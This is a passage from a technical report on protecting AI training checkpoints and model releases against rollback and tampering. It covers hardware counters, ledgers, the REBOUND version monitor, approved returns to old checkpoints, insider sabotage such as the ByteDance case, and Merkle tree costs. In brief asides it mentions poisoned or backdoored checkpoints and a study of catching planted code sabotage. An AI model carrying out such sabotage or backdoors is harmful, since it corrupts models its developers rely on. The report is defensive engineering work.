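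A public log is therefore a rather awkward anchor for restarts, but it doesn't depend on the developer or the cloud company. An auditor could use it later to confirm that a checkpoint existed at a certain time, or to notice that the developer had quietly gone back to an older one. The entries reveal how often the run saves, but not the weights.

### Attacks on the anchor

A virtual machine usually has no TPM chip, so the cloud provider supplies a virtual TPM, a program that imitates one. The counter's value has to be stored somewhere while that program is off. If it is stored in a file on the host's disk, even an encrypted one, an attacker who restores an old checkpoint can also restore the counter file from the same day. The counter then matches the record, and the check succeeds. A virtual TPM that runs inside the TEE and stores nothing avoids this attack, but its counter resets at every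 restart, so it can't serve as an anchor.

An attacker can also clone the training job's virtual machine and run both copies, each with valid keys and a valid checkpoint. Palæmon detects this because the first copy to start raises the hardware counter, and the second exits when it finds a higher number than it expects. With Nimble, both copies may try to append version 104, but the ledger accepts only one entry at that position. ROLLBACCINE requires the owner or a trusted service to give every restarted machine a new identity, and the other machines then ignore the old one. All three defences depend on a counter or ledger that the attacker can't clone.

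If enough of a group's servers return old numbers, the inequality above no longer holds and the rollback succeeds. While the servers' TEEs work, the cloud company can't make them do this, even if it owns all of them. But it can switch them all off, which erases the number from memory and prevents the job from restarting. ROLLBACCINE also stops when an attacker hits every machine at once. An operator under pressure could then let a rollback through by setting up a new group and entering whatever version number the disk supplies. The developer should keep a separate record of the last root in case this happens.

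Breaking the endorsers' TEEs is worse, because it lets an attacker sign an old entry as the latest. Angel and colleagues note that current Intel, AMD and Amazon TEEs don't protect against an attacker with physical access to the machine. They accept this risk because customers who run programs in a cloud TEE already do, but it means the anchor adds no protection against the cloud company's own technicians. Using hardware from several makers helps only if no maker supplies too many of the servers. In the example with five servers and four required answers, at most two servers could safely share the same flaw.

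Even a perfect counter can't prevent rollback if the attacker breaks the TEE that runs the training job and takes its key. The attacker can then label the old checkpoint as version 104, sign the record and raise the counter in the normal way.

### What Linux disk encryption offers in 2026

A developer can't yet get rollback protection by switching on a standard Linux feature. *Full disk encryption for confidential computing guests in the cloud* (Sinha, 2026), a June talk by a Red Hat engineer, recommends dm-verity for data that never changes. LUKS, which encrypts each part of the disk, is the standard for disks that programs write to.

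The current version, LUKS2, has an authenticated mode that detects altered data but takes more space and runs slower. Its developers still label this mode experimental, and Sinha says that protection against rollback and replay "remains a challenge" even with it. The talk also lists a trusted virtual TPM among its assumptions, so it does not address the attack on the TPM's own file.

The training program can fill part of the gap without changes to Linux. It can keep its checkpoints on an ordinary encrypted disk, compute one root for each, and send that root to a ledger or a database that the storage administrators can't reach. This protects the checkpoints, but not the other files on the disk. Unless dm-verity or attestation covers the training program, an attacker could still restore an old version of it, including one from before the developer added the check.

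## Telling an approved return to an old checkpoint from an attack

A counter or ledger lets a restarted job reject every checkpoint except the newest, but developers sometimes return to an older one on purpose. After a spike in the training loss, engineers may restart from a checkpoint saved before the spike and skip the data that seems to have caused it. If a faulty GPU has been corrupting results for a day, the last good checkpoint is a day old. When a new release has problems, the quickest fix is usually to redeploy the previous one.

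A rule that accepts only the highest version blocks approved returns to an old checkpoint as well as attacks. The storage returns the same files, Merkle root and signature in both cases, so the data can't be used to tell them apart. An engineer in a hurry might then turn off the check for one restart, giving an attacker a chance to substitute an unapproved old checkpoint.

### The newest version, the permitted versions and the version to load

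Suppose a company has published releases 1 to 5 of a model. It withdrew releases 1 and 2 after users found a way around their safeguards. Release 5 gave garbled answers, so the company moved its servers back to release 4.

- The **newest version** is release 5.
- The **permitted versions** are releases 3, 4 and 5. The company still allows engineers to load release 5 to find the fault.
- The **selected version**, the one a particular job should load now, is release 4 for the servers. For an evaluation job that compares old releases, it may be release 3.

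A highest-version rule accepts only release 5, which the servers should not run. A signature check accepts all five releases. A list of permitted versions is better because it narrows the choice to three, but an attacker who controls the storage could still put back release 3 undetected. The server has to get the selected version number from a source that the attacker can't alter.

In an undisturbed training run, the newest checkpoint is also the permitted one and the selected one, so a version counter is enough to detect a rollback. These checkpoints differ only when somebody makes a decision, such as approving a return to an older checkpoint, and a version counter cannot record that decision.

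### A history of decisions

The developer can fix this by numbering the decisions instead. The developer keeps an append-only history and anchors its latest record with a counter or a ledger, as the previous section described. Each record contains the action (such as saving a checkpoint or returning to an old one), the root to load from now on, the record that the weights came from, the reason for the action and the people who approved it.

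In this example, a run saves a checkpoint every 50 steps, or about every ten minutes. The loss spikes shortly before record 1,041, and the engineers decide to go back to checkpoint 900.

| Record | Action | Root to load | Weights came from | Training step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 900 | Save | R900 | Record 899 | 45,000 |
| … | … | … | … | … |
| 1,040 | Save | R1040 | Record 1,039 | 52,000 |
| 1,041 | Save | R1041 | Record 1,040 | 52,050 |
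| 1,042 | Return, approved by two engineers after a loss spike | R900 | Record 900 | 45,000 |
| 1,043 | Save | R1043 | Record 1,042 | 45,050 |

The approved return adds record 1,042 to the history and moves the weights back by 7,050 steps, or 23.5 hours of training. A job that restarts just after the decision gets the number 1,042 from the anchor, reads record 1,042 and loads the files that match R900. If an attacker offers checkpoint 1,041, the job refuses it, even though that checkpoint is further along in training. An hour earlier, before the decision, the job would have accepted checkpoint 1,041 and refused checkpoint 900.

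Skipping data complicates this, because if the engineers move the checkpoint's data position past the suspect batches, the checkpoint no longer matches R900. They can save the edited checkpoint under a new root, with record 900 as its origin, or leave the checkpoint unchanged and write the new data position into record 1,042. The second option makes the change easier to review, because anyone can see that only the data position differs.

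Returning to an old checkpoint also requires that its files still exist. In the running example, keeping every checkpoint from 900 to 1,041 would take about 795 TB. Keeping only the latest ten would take 56 TB but would reach back less than two hours, so checkpoint 900 would be gone. Also keeping one checkpoint a day for longer would add little storage. The records are tiny, so the developer can keep them all.

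### How REBOUND carries out a return

Burke, Vahldiek-Oberwagner and colleagues built REBOUND on this principle (*It's a Feature, Not a Bug*, 2025). They point out that *Memoir*, *ROTE*, *Ariadne* and *Nimble* treat every return to an old state as an attack. REBOUND sends every change through one isolated, trusted program called the reference monitor. The monitor maintains three append-only Merkle trees on untrusted storage. One lists every version of every object with its hash, another lists named snapshots (sets of versions that belong together), and the third is an audit log. The monitor hashes the three roots into a single root and ties it to a monotonic counter.

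To return to an old version, the monitor takes these steps:

1. It logs who asked for the return, the target and the justification.
2. It looks up the target in the trees and checks the entry against the current root.
3. It stops if a required approval is missing or if someone has withdrawn the target.
4. It adds a new version that reuses the old hash, with an origin pointer to the version it came from.
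5. It logs the completion, computes and stores the new root, and raises the counter.

Checking against the current root in step 2 prevents what Burke and colleagues call a second-order rollback attack. If the list of available checkpoints had its own signature but no link to the current root, an attacker could return last month's list, which still includes a checkpoint the developer has since withdrawn. An engineer would then choose that checkpoint in good faith and approve the attacker's rollback.

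After a crash, REBOUND raises the counter by two, a rule it takes from *Ariadne*. In the previous section's example, a crash leaves record 103 on the disk while the counter is still at 102. Raising the counter to 104 invalidates the unfinished record. It can still be unclear which saved state to resume from, and the paper leaves the rules for that choice to future work.

REBOUND's threat model includes two attackers. The external attacker, the one assumed so far, controls the storage and can crash the machine. The internal attacker is an authorised user, or someone who has taken over that user's account, and can order returns and withdrawals. REBOUND stops the external attacker from passing off old data as current. It also stops the internal attacker from hiding harmful orders, though not from giving them. Its security argument is informal, unlike those for *Nimble* and *Memoir*.

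Burke and colleagues tested REBOUND on software releases, running three small and medium-sized projects through GitLab on Amazon machines with AMD SEV-SNP:

| Operation | Result |
|---|---|
| Build and deploy the SQLite database | About 230 seconds, up from 220 |
| Build and deploy the two smaller projects | Less than 1 second added |
| Return to an earlier release | About 20 seconds, of which REBOUND added less than 1 |
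| Record a new version of one object | 0.4 seconds at first, 0.5 to 1 second after 100 releases of 25 objects |
| Look up a version | Less than 13 milliseconds |

REBOUND takes at least ten times as long as *Nimble* to record an update, which Burke and colleagues attribute largely to the software library they used for the trees. A one-second delay makes no difference to a training job that records one root every ten minutes.

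None of the tests involved a checkpoint of realistic size. The application computes the hashes before it calls REBOUND, so these figures exclude the time to hash 5.6 TB. Each save of a single object adds three entries to the trees, so the 4,320 saves in a 30-day run would add about 13,000 entries, nearly five times as many as in the largest test. Lookups should slow down only slightly, since the time they take grows with the height of the tree.

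Git, the usual tool for tracking versions of source code, is not enough to distinguish an approved return from an attack. An attacker who controls the storage can present an old copy of a Git repository as the current one. Git's reset command also rewrites the history in place, which leaves no permanent record that somebody chose to go back to an earlier version.

### Minimum versions and withdrawals

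When a release is unsafe, the developer must prevent anyone from returning to it, even with approval. The simplest way is to set a minimum permitted version. In the example with five releases, the minimum is 3, so a machine refuses releases 1 and 2 whatever else the records contain. The minimum has to be part of the anchored history, or an attacker could roll it back too. If the developer withdraws the release that the servers are running, the record that withdraws it should also select a replacement. Otherwise the servers will have nothing to load at the next restart.

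A single minimum version number works when every release before some point shares a fault, but it can't exclude release 4 while allowing release 3. It also fails when the older versions are the good ones. If the developer learns that poisoned data entered the training run at step 48,000, checkpoints 960 to 1,041 are suspect and checkpoint 900 is fine. Any minimum high enough to block the suspect checkpoints would also block checkpoint 900.

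REBOUND handles such cases with tombstones, entries that mark one version or one snapshot as no longer eligible. The monitor never deletes a tombstone, so an attacker can't make that version or snapshot eligible again by removing its tombstone. The developer may delete the data itself afterwards.

However, a tombstone in REBOUND applies to a version number, and a return gives old contents a new number. If the engineers later withdraw checkpoint 900, they also have to withdraw record 1,042, which points to the same weights. A developer building a similar system for weights could attach the withdrawal to the root instead, which would cover every record that uses that root. An attacker or a careless colleague could still get around this by changing one unimportant weight and saving the file again, because the new file would have a different root.

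### Fine-tunes and quantized copies turn the line into a graph

So far each version has had one successor at most, apart from the branch that a return creates. Finished models have many. Developers fine-tune them for particular uses, quantize them for smaller machines, prune them (remove weights that matter little) and train adapters, small sets of extra weights that a program loads alongside the original. *Scalable GPU-Based Integrity Verification for Large Machine Learning Models* notes that each of these needs its own hash and signature. The versions then form a graph:

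```
release 1 ──── release 2 ──── release 3
    │              │
    │              ├── medical fine-tune of 2
    │              └── 4-bit copy of 2
    │
    └── 4-bit copy of 1   (made after release 3)
```

The newest file in this graph, the 4-bit copy of release 1, contains the oldest weights and lacks the corrections in releases 2 and 3, so "newest" could mean either the latest file or the latest weights. Each branch therefore needs its own selected version, and a job must specify its branch by name. Otherwise an attacker could give a server the current version of the wrong branch, such as another customer's fine-tune.

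Withdrawals also have to follow the graph. If release 2 contains a backdoor, its fine-tune and its 4-bit copy probably contain it too, and the developer should block both until someone has tested them. If only the conversion to 4 bits went wrong, release 2 is unaffected. The graph shows which models to examine, but people have to determine how far the fault spreads. For example, further training might remove a weakness from a fine-tune or leave it in place.

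An adapter needs a record that includes both its own root and its base model's root. If the roots were in separate records, an attacker could combine a current adapter with a withdrawn base model. For fine-tunes that change only some layers, Gan and Ghodsi's system can record a hash for each layer, so an auditor can confirm that the remaining layers are identical to those of the original model.

REBOUND's origin pointers are enough to reconstruct a history that includes returns to old checkpoints. They only connect versions of the same object, so a developer would have to add links from a quantized copy or an adapter to its base model.

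### An insider with permission to write

These checks assume that the people and programs that add records can be trusted. An employee with permission to save checkpoints can save a sabotaged one. The program computes a correct root for it, the root enters the history as the next record, and every machine that loads the checkpoint finds it intact, current and selected.

A well-known insider case at an AI developer occurred at ByteDance in 2024. Reuters (Mo and Goh, 2024) relayed a Chinese newspaper's account of an internal memo that accused an intern of sabotaging a team's training tasks through "code manipulation and unauthorized modifications". ByteDance said it had dismissed the intern in August and called rumours of multimillion-dollar losses "seriously exaggerated".

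The two sides still disagree about what happened, according to *投毒事件双方说法分歧* (2026) from the Chinese news site iFeng. The former intern said in October 2026 that he had interfered with one colleague's runs about five times over some ten days. Former colleagues allege that the interference affected two projects for four months. A court ordered him to pay 500,000 yuan for breach of contract but rejected ByteDance's claim for 8 million, and ByteDance has appealed.

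The colleagues' allegations, which no court has confirmed, include two kinds of tampering that a root check would handle very differently. iFeng's *投毒事件受害者发声反驳* (2026) reports their claim that someone altered a language model's weights in a shared directory, and that training recovered once a researcher downloaded a fresh copy. Checking the file against its published hash at each load would have exposed such a change immediately. Gan and Ghodsi cite the ByteDance case as a reason to verify files before every use, which is sound advice for a file like this one.

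The colleagues also say they found modified code in PyTorch, the library that ran the training. A Merkle root over the checkpoints can't reveal this, just as a signature can't reveal weights poisoned before signing. The developer could detect the changed library by checking the software with dm-verity or attestation, but an insider who writes the training code can put the sabotage into an approved version.

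Other companies face the same risk. Sina's *北京首例“破坏人工智能模型刑事案件”宣判* (2026) covers an algorithm engineer in Beijing who received five years and ten months in prison in a case about sabotaging an AI model.

**Restricted signing** leaves an attacker fewer ways to tamper with checkpoints. The developer can give the key for new checkpoints only to the attested training program and keep the key for releases on a separate machine. Employees then can't sign a file by hand, and someone who edits a stored shard can't produce a matching record. Employees can still influence what the training program does through its code, settings or data. Key theft is a separate problem, covered in the section on signatures.

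**Separate approval** requires a second person to approve the most consequential actions. Nobody can review six checkpoints an hour, so routine saves have to go through automatically, but returns, withdrawals and releases are rare enough to review. Withdrawals need a second person as much as returns do, because an insider could withdraw every good checkpoint and then delete the data. A waiting period before deletion would also help. Burke and colleagues suggest requiring two of three people to approve a tombstone and limiting how many each person can issue, but they leave both ideas, and how to write approval rules in general, to future work.

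The second person sees only a 32-byte root, which doesn't show how the model behaves. Their approval gives more protection if the evaluation job signs its results together with the root of the weights it tested, because the approver can then confirm that the release has the same root. Otherwise, an insider could have a good model tested and submit a different one for release.

An audit log records which account gave an order, when, and the reason entered. The reason may be false, but investigators can compare it with other evidence. If record 1,042 gives a loss spike as the reason, the training logs should show one. If an attacker took over an engineer's account, the log will name the engineer, not the attacker. The log deters only people who expect someone to read it.

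A sabotaged model can pass all three controls because they establish who approved a root, not whether the weights are good. Reviewing the code helps but is unreliable. In tests reported in *Research sabotage in ML codebases*, human reviewers and Gemini 3.1 Pro, which has since been superseded, each found the planted flaw only about half the time.

After a developer discovers sabotage, the history shows which checkpoints and models descend from the affected ones, and the engineers can approve a return to the last checkpoint saved before the sabotage began. They have to use other evidence to establish when it began. In the ByteDance dispute, one side's account covers ten days and the other's four months. A team that trusted the shorter account could return to a checkpoint that was already damaged, and that checkpoint would pass every check.

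## The cost of updating the tree while a model trains

Every record in such a history needs a root, and in the running example the training job has to compute a new one from 5.6 TB of data about every ten minutes. The tree adds very little to the work of hashing the data, because a training job writes its checkpoint in long stretches and changes nearly all of it. In published measurements, a Merkle tree reduced the speed of some cloud disks by three quarters, but the programs tested kept changing small blocks scattered across a disk.

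### Why small scattered writes are slow

A 1 TB disk has about 268 million blocks of 4 KB, so a binary tree over them has 28 levels. Each time a program changes a block, the disk software must compute 28 hashes to update the root. Burke and colleagues measured the effect on an Amazon machine with a fast solid-state disk. In their main test, 99 per cent of the operations were 32 KB writes, and most went to a small set of blocks, as on real cloud disks. Compared with encryption alone, a balanced binary tree reduced throughput (the amount of data read and written per second) by nearly 60 per cent on a 16 MB disk and by 75 per cent on a 4 TB disk.

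Reads add little overhead because the software keeps recently verified hashes in trusted memory, and a check can stop at the first hash it finds there. A write changes every hash on the path to the root, so it can't stop early.

The processor was the bottleneck in these tests, and the disk spent much of its time waiting. For one 32 KB write to a 1 GB disk, whose tree has 18 levels, the times were roughly:

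```
encrypt one 4 KB block and compute its MAC         2 µs
update 18 levels at 0.93 µs each               16.75 µs
do this for eight blocks, one after another      150 µs
write the data itself to the disk                 60 µs
```

The software locks the whole tree during each update, so it has to update the eight blocks one at a time. This wastes a lot of work when the blocks are neighbours, because their paths to the root are the same above the lowest three levels. Eight separate updates compute 144 hashes above the leaves, whereas a single combined update would need 22.

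A tree with more children per node has fewer levels, but each hash covers more data. Of the trees Burke and colleagues tested, those with 64 children per node were the slowest, but those with four or eight still lost about 70 per cent of throughput at 4 TB.

### Trees that adapt to the busiest blocks

If a program uses some blocks far more than others, the tree can place those blocks nearer the root. Burke and colleagues show that finding the best such tree is the same problem as designing a Huffman code, which compresses text by giving frequent letters short codes. Both minimise an average:

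```
average hashes per access = f1·d1 + f2·d2 + … + fn·dn

f = the share of accesses that go to a block
d = the number of levels between that block and the root
```

Suppose four blocks receive 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and 1/8 of the accesses. A balanced tree needs two hashes for each access. Placing the blocks at depths 1, 2, 3 and 3 lowers the average to 1.75 hashes.

Building the best tree requires knowing all the accesses in advance. Burke and colleagues' Dynamic Merkle Tree approximates it during use. After about one access in a hundred, the software moves the accessed block's parent node up the tree, and nodes that have already risen move up more levels at a time. Each move changes which hashes belong under which parent, so the software has to verify the neighbouring hashes first and then recompute everything up to the root. Moving nodes rarely keeps this extra work manageable.

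Burke and colleagues reported that the adaptive tree's gain over a balanced binary tree grew with disk size. Its throughput was 1.3 times the balanced tree's at 16 MB, 1.6 times at 1 GB, 1.9 times at 64 GB and 2.2 times at 4 TB. On a recorded workload from Alibaba's cloud, it was 1.3 times the balanced tree's at 4 TB. When a program used all blocks equally, the adaptive tree was 6 per cent slower because it kept moving nodes without any benefit.

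Each full checkpoint save writes every block once, so f is the same for every block. A balanced tree is already the best one in this case, and an adaptive tree can only be slower.

The adaptive tree is also slow with larger writes. In *Efficient Storage Integrity in Adversarial Settings*, Burke and colleagues tested it on a different server, where it was 67 per cent slower than encryption alone with 32 KB writes and nearly 80 per cent slower with 256 KB writes. They then changed the design so that writes don't normally wait for tree updates. The software puts new MACs in a queue in trusted memory, and a background thread updates the tree. A second write to the same block replaces the first one's entry in the queue. The software still verifies every read before it returns the data. When the program forces its data onto the disk, it waits until the queue is empty and the new root is safe.

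The tests simulated storing the root with a 5-millisecond pause. With at least 1,000 writes between pauses, the design reached over 85 per cent of the throughput of encryption alone, and it was up to 5.5 times as fast as earlier trees. Simpler batching is riskier because it also postpones the checks on reads. With batches of 100,000 blocks, a program worked with unverified data for 0.8 seconds on average.

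### Writing to a log instead of overwriting

Xu and colleagues describe the same problem as write amplification, meaning that the disk writes more than the program requested. They compare against SGX-PFS, Intel's protected file system for SGX programs, which overwrites blocks in place and protects them with a Merkle tree. If the tree has H levels, changing one block can force H writes. SGX-PFS also saves the old versions of changed nodes in a journal so that it can recover from a crash, which can raise this to 2H writes.

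They found that reading and writing tree nodes was a dominant source of overhead, whereas Burke and colleagues found it negligible. This is probably because SGX-PFS keeps data and tree nodes in the same cache, where data blocks outnumber nodes by about a hundred to one and push them out. The journal adds further writes. Either processor time or disk time can therefore limit a tree's speed, depending on its implementation.

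MlsDisk, Xu and colleagues' virtual disk, appends each new version of a data block to a log instead of overwriting the old one, and records the new version's location, key and MAC in an index. The index is also made up of logs, each with its own small Merkle tree, and a journal holds the roots of those trees. Each journal block contains the MAC of the previous block. Merkle trees cover less than 2 per cent of the stored data, so changing a data block no longer causes a chain of updates across the whole disk.

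| Test | MlsDisk compared with SGX-PFS | MlsDisk compared with encryption and MACs only |
|---|---|---|
| Random writes | 7.3 to 21.1 times as fast (all write tests) | 1.1 to 8.9 times as fast |
| Sequential writes | Included in the range above | 10% slower |
| Reads | 1.4 to 2.4 times as fast | 6 to 11% slower |
| Recorded server workloads | 1.4 to 3.6 times as fast | About equal in four of five |

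The 21.1 figure comes from a comparison with a slow system on the kind of work that suits MlsDisk best. The software also has to clean up outdated blocks, and it reserves about 10 per cent of the disk for this.

Xu and colleagues ran all these tests without their extension that protects against whole-disk rollback. That extension would make every forced write wait for a separate trusted store. The SGX counter can be incremented only 13 times a second, so a database that forces its data to disk hundreds of times a second would become very slow, but a checkpoint needs only one increment per save.

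The most relevant result in the table for checkpoints is the 10 per cent loss on sequential writes, which a training job could easily tolerate. But MlsDisk protects each machine's disk separately, so a job spread over 1,000 machines still needs one root over all the shards.

### Hashing a 5.6 TB checkpoint

Zheng (2025), in *Beyond Throughput*, classes language-model checkpoints as large sequential writes of 1 GB to 16 TB. The storage system may not receive them sequentially, however. MLCommons, an industry group that publishes benchmarks, says that hundreds of processes write at once and their data becomes interleaved on the disks. A tree inside the storage system would have to handle these interleaved writes, whereas the training program can hash each shard in order before sending it.

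The 5.6 TB checkpoint, cut into 1 MiB chunks, has about 5.34 million leaves, and the longest path from leaf to root is 23 levels. If the program hashes all the leaves and then builds the tree once, it computes about 5.34 million parent hashes, one fewer than the number of leaves. If it updates the tree after each leaf, it recomputes the whole path every time and computes about 23 times as many parent hashes.

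The table gives the time on a single processor core, assuming that SHA-256 runs at 1 GB/s, a cautious figure for a recent server processor, and that each parent hash takes 0.49 microseconds, the time Burke and colleagues measured for 64 bytes of input.

| 5.6 TB checkpoint | 1 MiB leaves | 4 KiB leaves |
|---|---|---|
| Leaves | 5.34 million | 1.37 billion |
| Longest path to the root | 23 levels | 31 levels |
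| Hashing the data | 93 minutes | 93 minutes |
| Parents, building the tree once | 2.6 seconds | 11 minutes |
| Parents, updating after every leaf | 1 minute | 5.7 hours |

Updating the tree after every leaf is wasteful, but with large leaves it adds only about 1 per cent to the time, because nearly all the work is hashing the data. With small leaves, updating this way takes almost four times as long as hashing the data. This can happen when a checkpoint is stored on a disk whose software treats each 4 KB block as a separate change.

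A cluster can divide the work. If each of 1,000 machines hashes its own 5.6 GB, the hashing takes 5.6 seconds on one core or 0.7 seconds on eight. Each machine then needs less than 3 milliseconds to build its subtree, and combining the 1,000 subtree roots takes half a millisecond. By comparison, the adaptive tree wrote about 200 MB/s in the later tests by Burke and colleagues. At that speed, writing 5.6 GB would take 28 seconds.

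Hashing can also keep pace with very fast storage. ALCF's *Aurora's DAOS and Lustre excel in MLPerf Storage Benchmark for large-scale AI* reports that part of the Aurora supercomputer's storage could store a full checkpoint of a 405-billion-parameter model in under 10 seconds. In the 2026 round of the same benchmark, the best checkpoint speed was 877 GiB/s, according to StorageReview's *MLPerf Storage v3.0*. At that speed, writing the example checkpoint would take six seconds, about as long as one core per machine needs to hash it.

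Since every save rewrites everything, one plain hash per shard would add as little work to the training job as a tree. The tree helps at loading, when a machine in a different arrangement of GPUs may need only parts of several shards.

### How often a training run saves

The time between checkpoints depends mostly on how often the cluster fails. MLCommons starts from the failures in Meta's Llama 3 run and aims for 20 checkpoints between failures, so that a failure destroys at most 5 per cent of the progress made since the previous failure. It also limits saving to 5 per cent of the time.

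| Source | Accelerators | Time between saves | Time for one save | Hashing 5.6 GB on one core, as a share of the interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lablup | 480 | 81.5 to 199 minutes | 18 to 32 seconds | About 0.1% or less |
| *FFTrainer* | Large runs in general | Typically 30 minutes | Not given | 0.3% |
| MLCommons | 16,000 | 9.3 minutes (target) | 28 seconds allowed | 1% |
| MLCommons | 100,000 | 1.5 minutes (target) | 4.4 seconds allowed | 6% |

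The first row comes from Lablup's *From Detection to Recovery* (2026), a report on training a 102-billion-parameter model on 60 machines in South Korea. The second gives the usual interval that *FFTrainer* cites from earlier large runs. StorageNewsletter (2025) estimates that 100,000 accelerators would suffer a failure every half-hour, which explains the short interval in the last row. In that row, 5.6 seconds on one core would be too slow, but a cluster of that size has far more than 1,000 machines, each with many cores.

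A save is complete only when the slowest machine has finished, so the average amount written per machine can mislead. At Lablup, the average machine wrote about 20 GB per checkpoint, but 48 of the machines wrote about 26 GB each and the other 12 wrote about 2 GB each. Hashing 26 GB takes 26 seconds on one core, which is longer than most of those saves took, but 3.3 seconds on eight cores.

Lablup uses a standard formula for the best interval T, where δ is the length of the pause for a save and M is the average time between failures:

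```
share of time lost = δ/T + T/(2M)
best interval      = √(2δM)
```

If each checkpoint pauses training for 18 seconds and a failure occurs every 56.2 hours, the best interval between checkpoints is 45 minutes, and the run loses 1.33 per cent of its time. If hashing lengthened every pause by 3.3 seconds, the loss would rise to 1.45 per cent. The program can avoid this increase by copying the state from the GPUs into ordinary memory, letting training continue, and hashing the copy before writing it out.

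Some researchers want to save a checkpoint after every iteration. *Checkmate* (2025) calculates that a failure among 16,000 GPUs wastes 4,096 GPU-hours on average when the run saves every 30 minutes. In the running example an iteration takes 12 seconds, so one core per machine could barely hash each state in time. Anchoring would be harder because 2.6 million new roots a year would wear out a TPM counter within months. A ledger could handle them, or the job could keep most of these checkpoints in the memory of other trusted machines, as *Robust LLM Training Infrastructure at ByteDance* (2025) describes, and anchor only those it writes to untrusted storage.

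### From a thousand shards to one current checkpoint

With so many machines involved, some shards may reach the storage and others not. *The Ghost in the Datacenter* (2026) gives a simple model. If a checkpoint has K parts and each is stored with probability q, independently of the others, the chance of ending up with only some of them is

```
1 − q^K − (1 − q)^K
```

If each of 1,000 parts has a 99.9 per cent chance of arriving, there is a 63 per cent chance that at least one will be missing. This calculation assumes that failures are independent, which real failures are not, so the exact figure means little. But developers still cannot rely on every part arriving, so the job needs a rule that prevents anyone from using an incomplete set.

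*Belayer* (2026) applies such a rule to AI agents in training, whose state consists of files and running processes. It marks a checkpoint as ready only after it has stored both, and otherwise discards the new one and keeps pointing to the old. A training job that also has to resist an attacker can extend the rule with roots and an anchor:

```
1  each machine     copy its state at step t into memory
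                    hash the chunks and build a subtree with root S
                    write the shard to a new place and force it onto the disk
                    send (machine, t, number of chunks, S) with a MAC

2  coordinator      wait for a message from every machine
                    check each MAC and that every t is the same
                    combine the messages into one root R
                    write the list of shards and force it onto the disk

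3  coordinator      store the version number and R in the anchor

4  coordinator      announce the checkpoint as current
                    allow the deletion of older checkpoints
```

Each machine has to hash the copy of its shard in memory, because if it wrote the shard to storage first and hashed what it read back, it could commit to an attacker's version. The MACs in step 1 are necessary because the attacker may also control the network. The number of chunks fixes the shape of each subtree.

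### A crash at each step

Suppose version 102 is current and the job is saving version 103.

| Moment of the crash | State of version 103 in storage | Version in the anchor | What the restarted job loads |
|---|---|---|---|
| While machines write their shards | Incomplete | 102 | 102 |
| After the last shard, before the roots are combined | All shards, no list | 102 | 102 |
| After the list, before the anchor changes | Complete | 102 | 102 |
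| During the change to the anchor | Complete | 102 or 103 | The version the anchor returns |
| After the anchor changes, before the announcement | Complete | 103 | 103 |
| During the deletion of version 101 | Complete | 103 | 103 |

The first three rows depend on step 1 writing to a new location. If the machines overwrote version 102, a crash halfway through would leave no complete checkpoint.

In the second and third rows, the job discards a checkpoint that may be good. Rescuing it by hashing the stored shards again and anchoring the result is unsafe, because the attacker could have changed a shard after the crash. But if only one machine failed and the coordinator already had that machine's message, the coordinator can continue.

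In the fifth row, DeepSpeed's "latest" file would still point to version 102, so the job has to use the anchor instead to choose which version to load. Only other readers and the program that deletes old versions rely on the announcement.

Attackers can exploit half-finished states. Xu and colleagues describe eviction attacks, in which an attacker captures a state that is on disk between two forced writes and that the program never meant to keep. One such attack gained full access to a Redis database on SGX-PFS. Here, an attacker who captures an incomplete version 103 gains nothing, because its root never entered the anchor.

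The storage may also confirm a write that it never carried out, or lose a shard after the anchor has changed. Many recovery systems would then load an older version without warning. In the design by Han and colleagues, the machines agree on the latest checkpoint that all of them can recover. That makes sense for ordinary failures, but it would let an attacker roll back the whole job by deleting one shard of the newest checkpoint. With an anchor, the job can detect that version 103 is missing. It should then stop and wait for someone to approve a return to version 102. The possible need for such a return is a good reason to keep several older checkpoints.

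The sequence can't detect a fault that was already in memory when the machines computed the hashes. *Why Atomicity Matters to AI/ML Infrastructure* (2026) suggests also running the loaded model on a fixed batch of data, comparing the loss with the value recorded at the save, and going back to an earlier checkpoint if they differ too much. This test may catch badly mixed weights, but it can't catch an outdated optimizer state because running the model doesn't use the optimizer. The fallback should also require approval, or an attacker who could make the test fail would have another way to force a rollback.

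### When most of the model stays the same

A tree again reduces hashing when whole chunks stay unchanged between checkpoints. If a developer trains an adapter with 1 per cent as many parameters as the model, the adapter's checkpoint is 56 GB at 14 bytes per parameter. At each save, the training job hashes only those 56 GB and combines the adapter's root with the base model's root, which it computed once.

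Freezing layers has a similar effect. Suppose the developer trains a tenth of the weights and freezes the rest. The frozen part needs no optimizer state, so it takes 720 GB in 16-bit form, and the trained part takes 560 GB. The job can reuse the old subtree roots for the frozen part if it has them in memory or checks them against the anchored root. Each layer should have its own subtree, so that its chunks stay the same wherever the layer sits in the file.

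Reinforcement learning looks like another good case. Developers use it late in training to reward a model for correct answers, and most of its updates are too small to change the stored weights. A weight stored in the 16-bit bfloat16 format changes only if an update exceeds roughly 1/256 of the weight's size. In *Understanding and Exploiting Weight Update Sparsity for Communication-Efficient Distributed RL*, Miahi and Belilovsky (2026) tested models with 0.5 to 7 billion parameters and found that about 99 per cent of the 16-bit weights stay exactly the same from one step to the next.

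But a leaf stays the same only if every weight in it does. If the changes are spread evenly, the chance for a leaf with w weights is 0.99^w:

| Leaf size | Weights in the leaf | Chance that the leaf is unchanged |
|---|---|---|
| 64 bytes | 32 | 72% |
| 4 KiB | 2,048 | About 1 in 900 million |
| 1 MiB | 524,288 | Practically zero |

Probably none of the 195 million small leaves in the 800 GB of weights would stay unchanged after a single training step. Some would if the leaves were only 64 bytes, but the tree's hashes would then take up as much space as the weights. More leaves would also stay unchanged if the changes clustered in a few tensors. But the 32-bit weights and the optimizer's averages, which make up 12 of the checkpoint's 14 bytes per parameter, would still change at nearly every position.

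It is better to commit to the changes themselves. Miahi and Belilovsky send each machine a patch that lists the changed positions and their new values. For a model of 14 GB, the patches averaged 108 MB. The receiving machine overwrites the old values and does no arithmetic on them, so its weights match the sender's bit for bit. Their system verifies each transfer with a checksum. To protect against an attacker as well, the sender could chain the patches and anchor the latest value of C:

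```
C(0) = root of a complete set of weights
C(t) = H( C(t − 1) ‖ H(patch t) )
```

A machine with verified weights from step t − 1 then needs to hash only the 108 MB patch. If an attacker drops, alters or reorders a patch, the result no longer matches C(t). The same chain would work for Han and colleagues' differential checkpoints, which store only what has changed since a full save. A machine with no stored weights needs a complete version and every later patch, so the developer should periodically publish a new complete version with its own root.

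The saving also shrinks as the gap between versions grows. Miahi and Belilovsky still found more than 98 per cent of the weights unchanged after eight steps. But *The Path Not Taken* (2025) compares a 1.5-billion-parameter model before and after a whole run of reinforcement learning and finds only 36.3 per cent of the weights unchanged.

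## Giving many accelerators the same version

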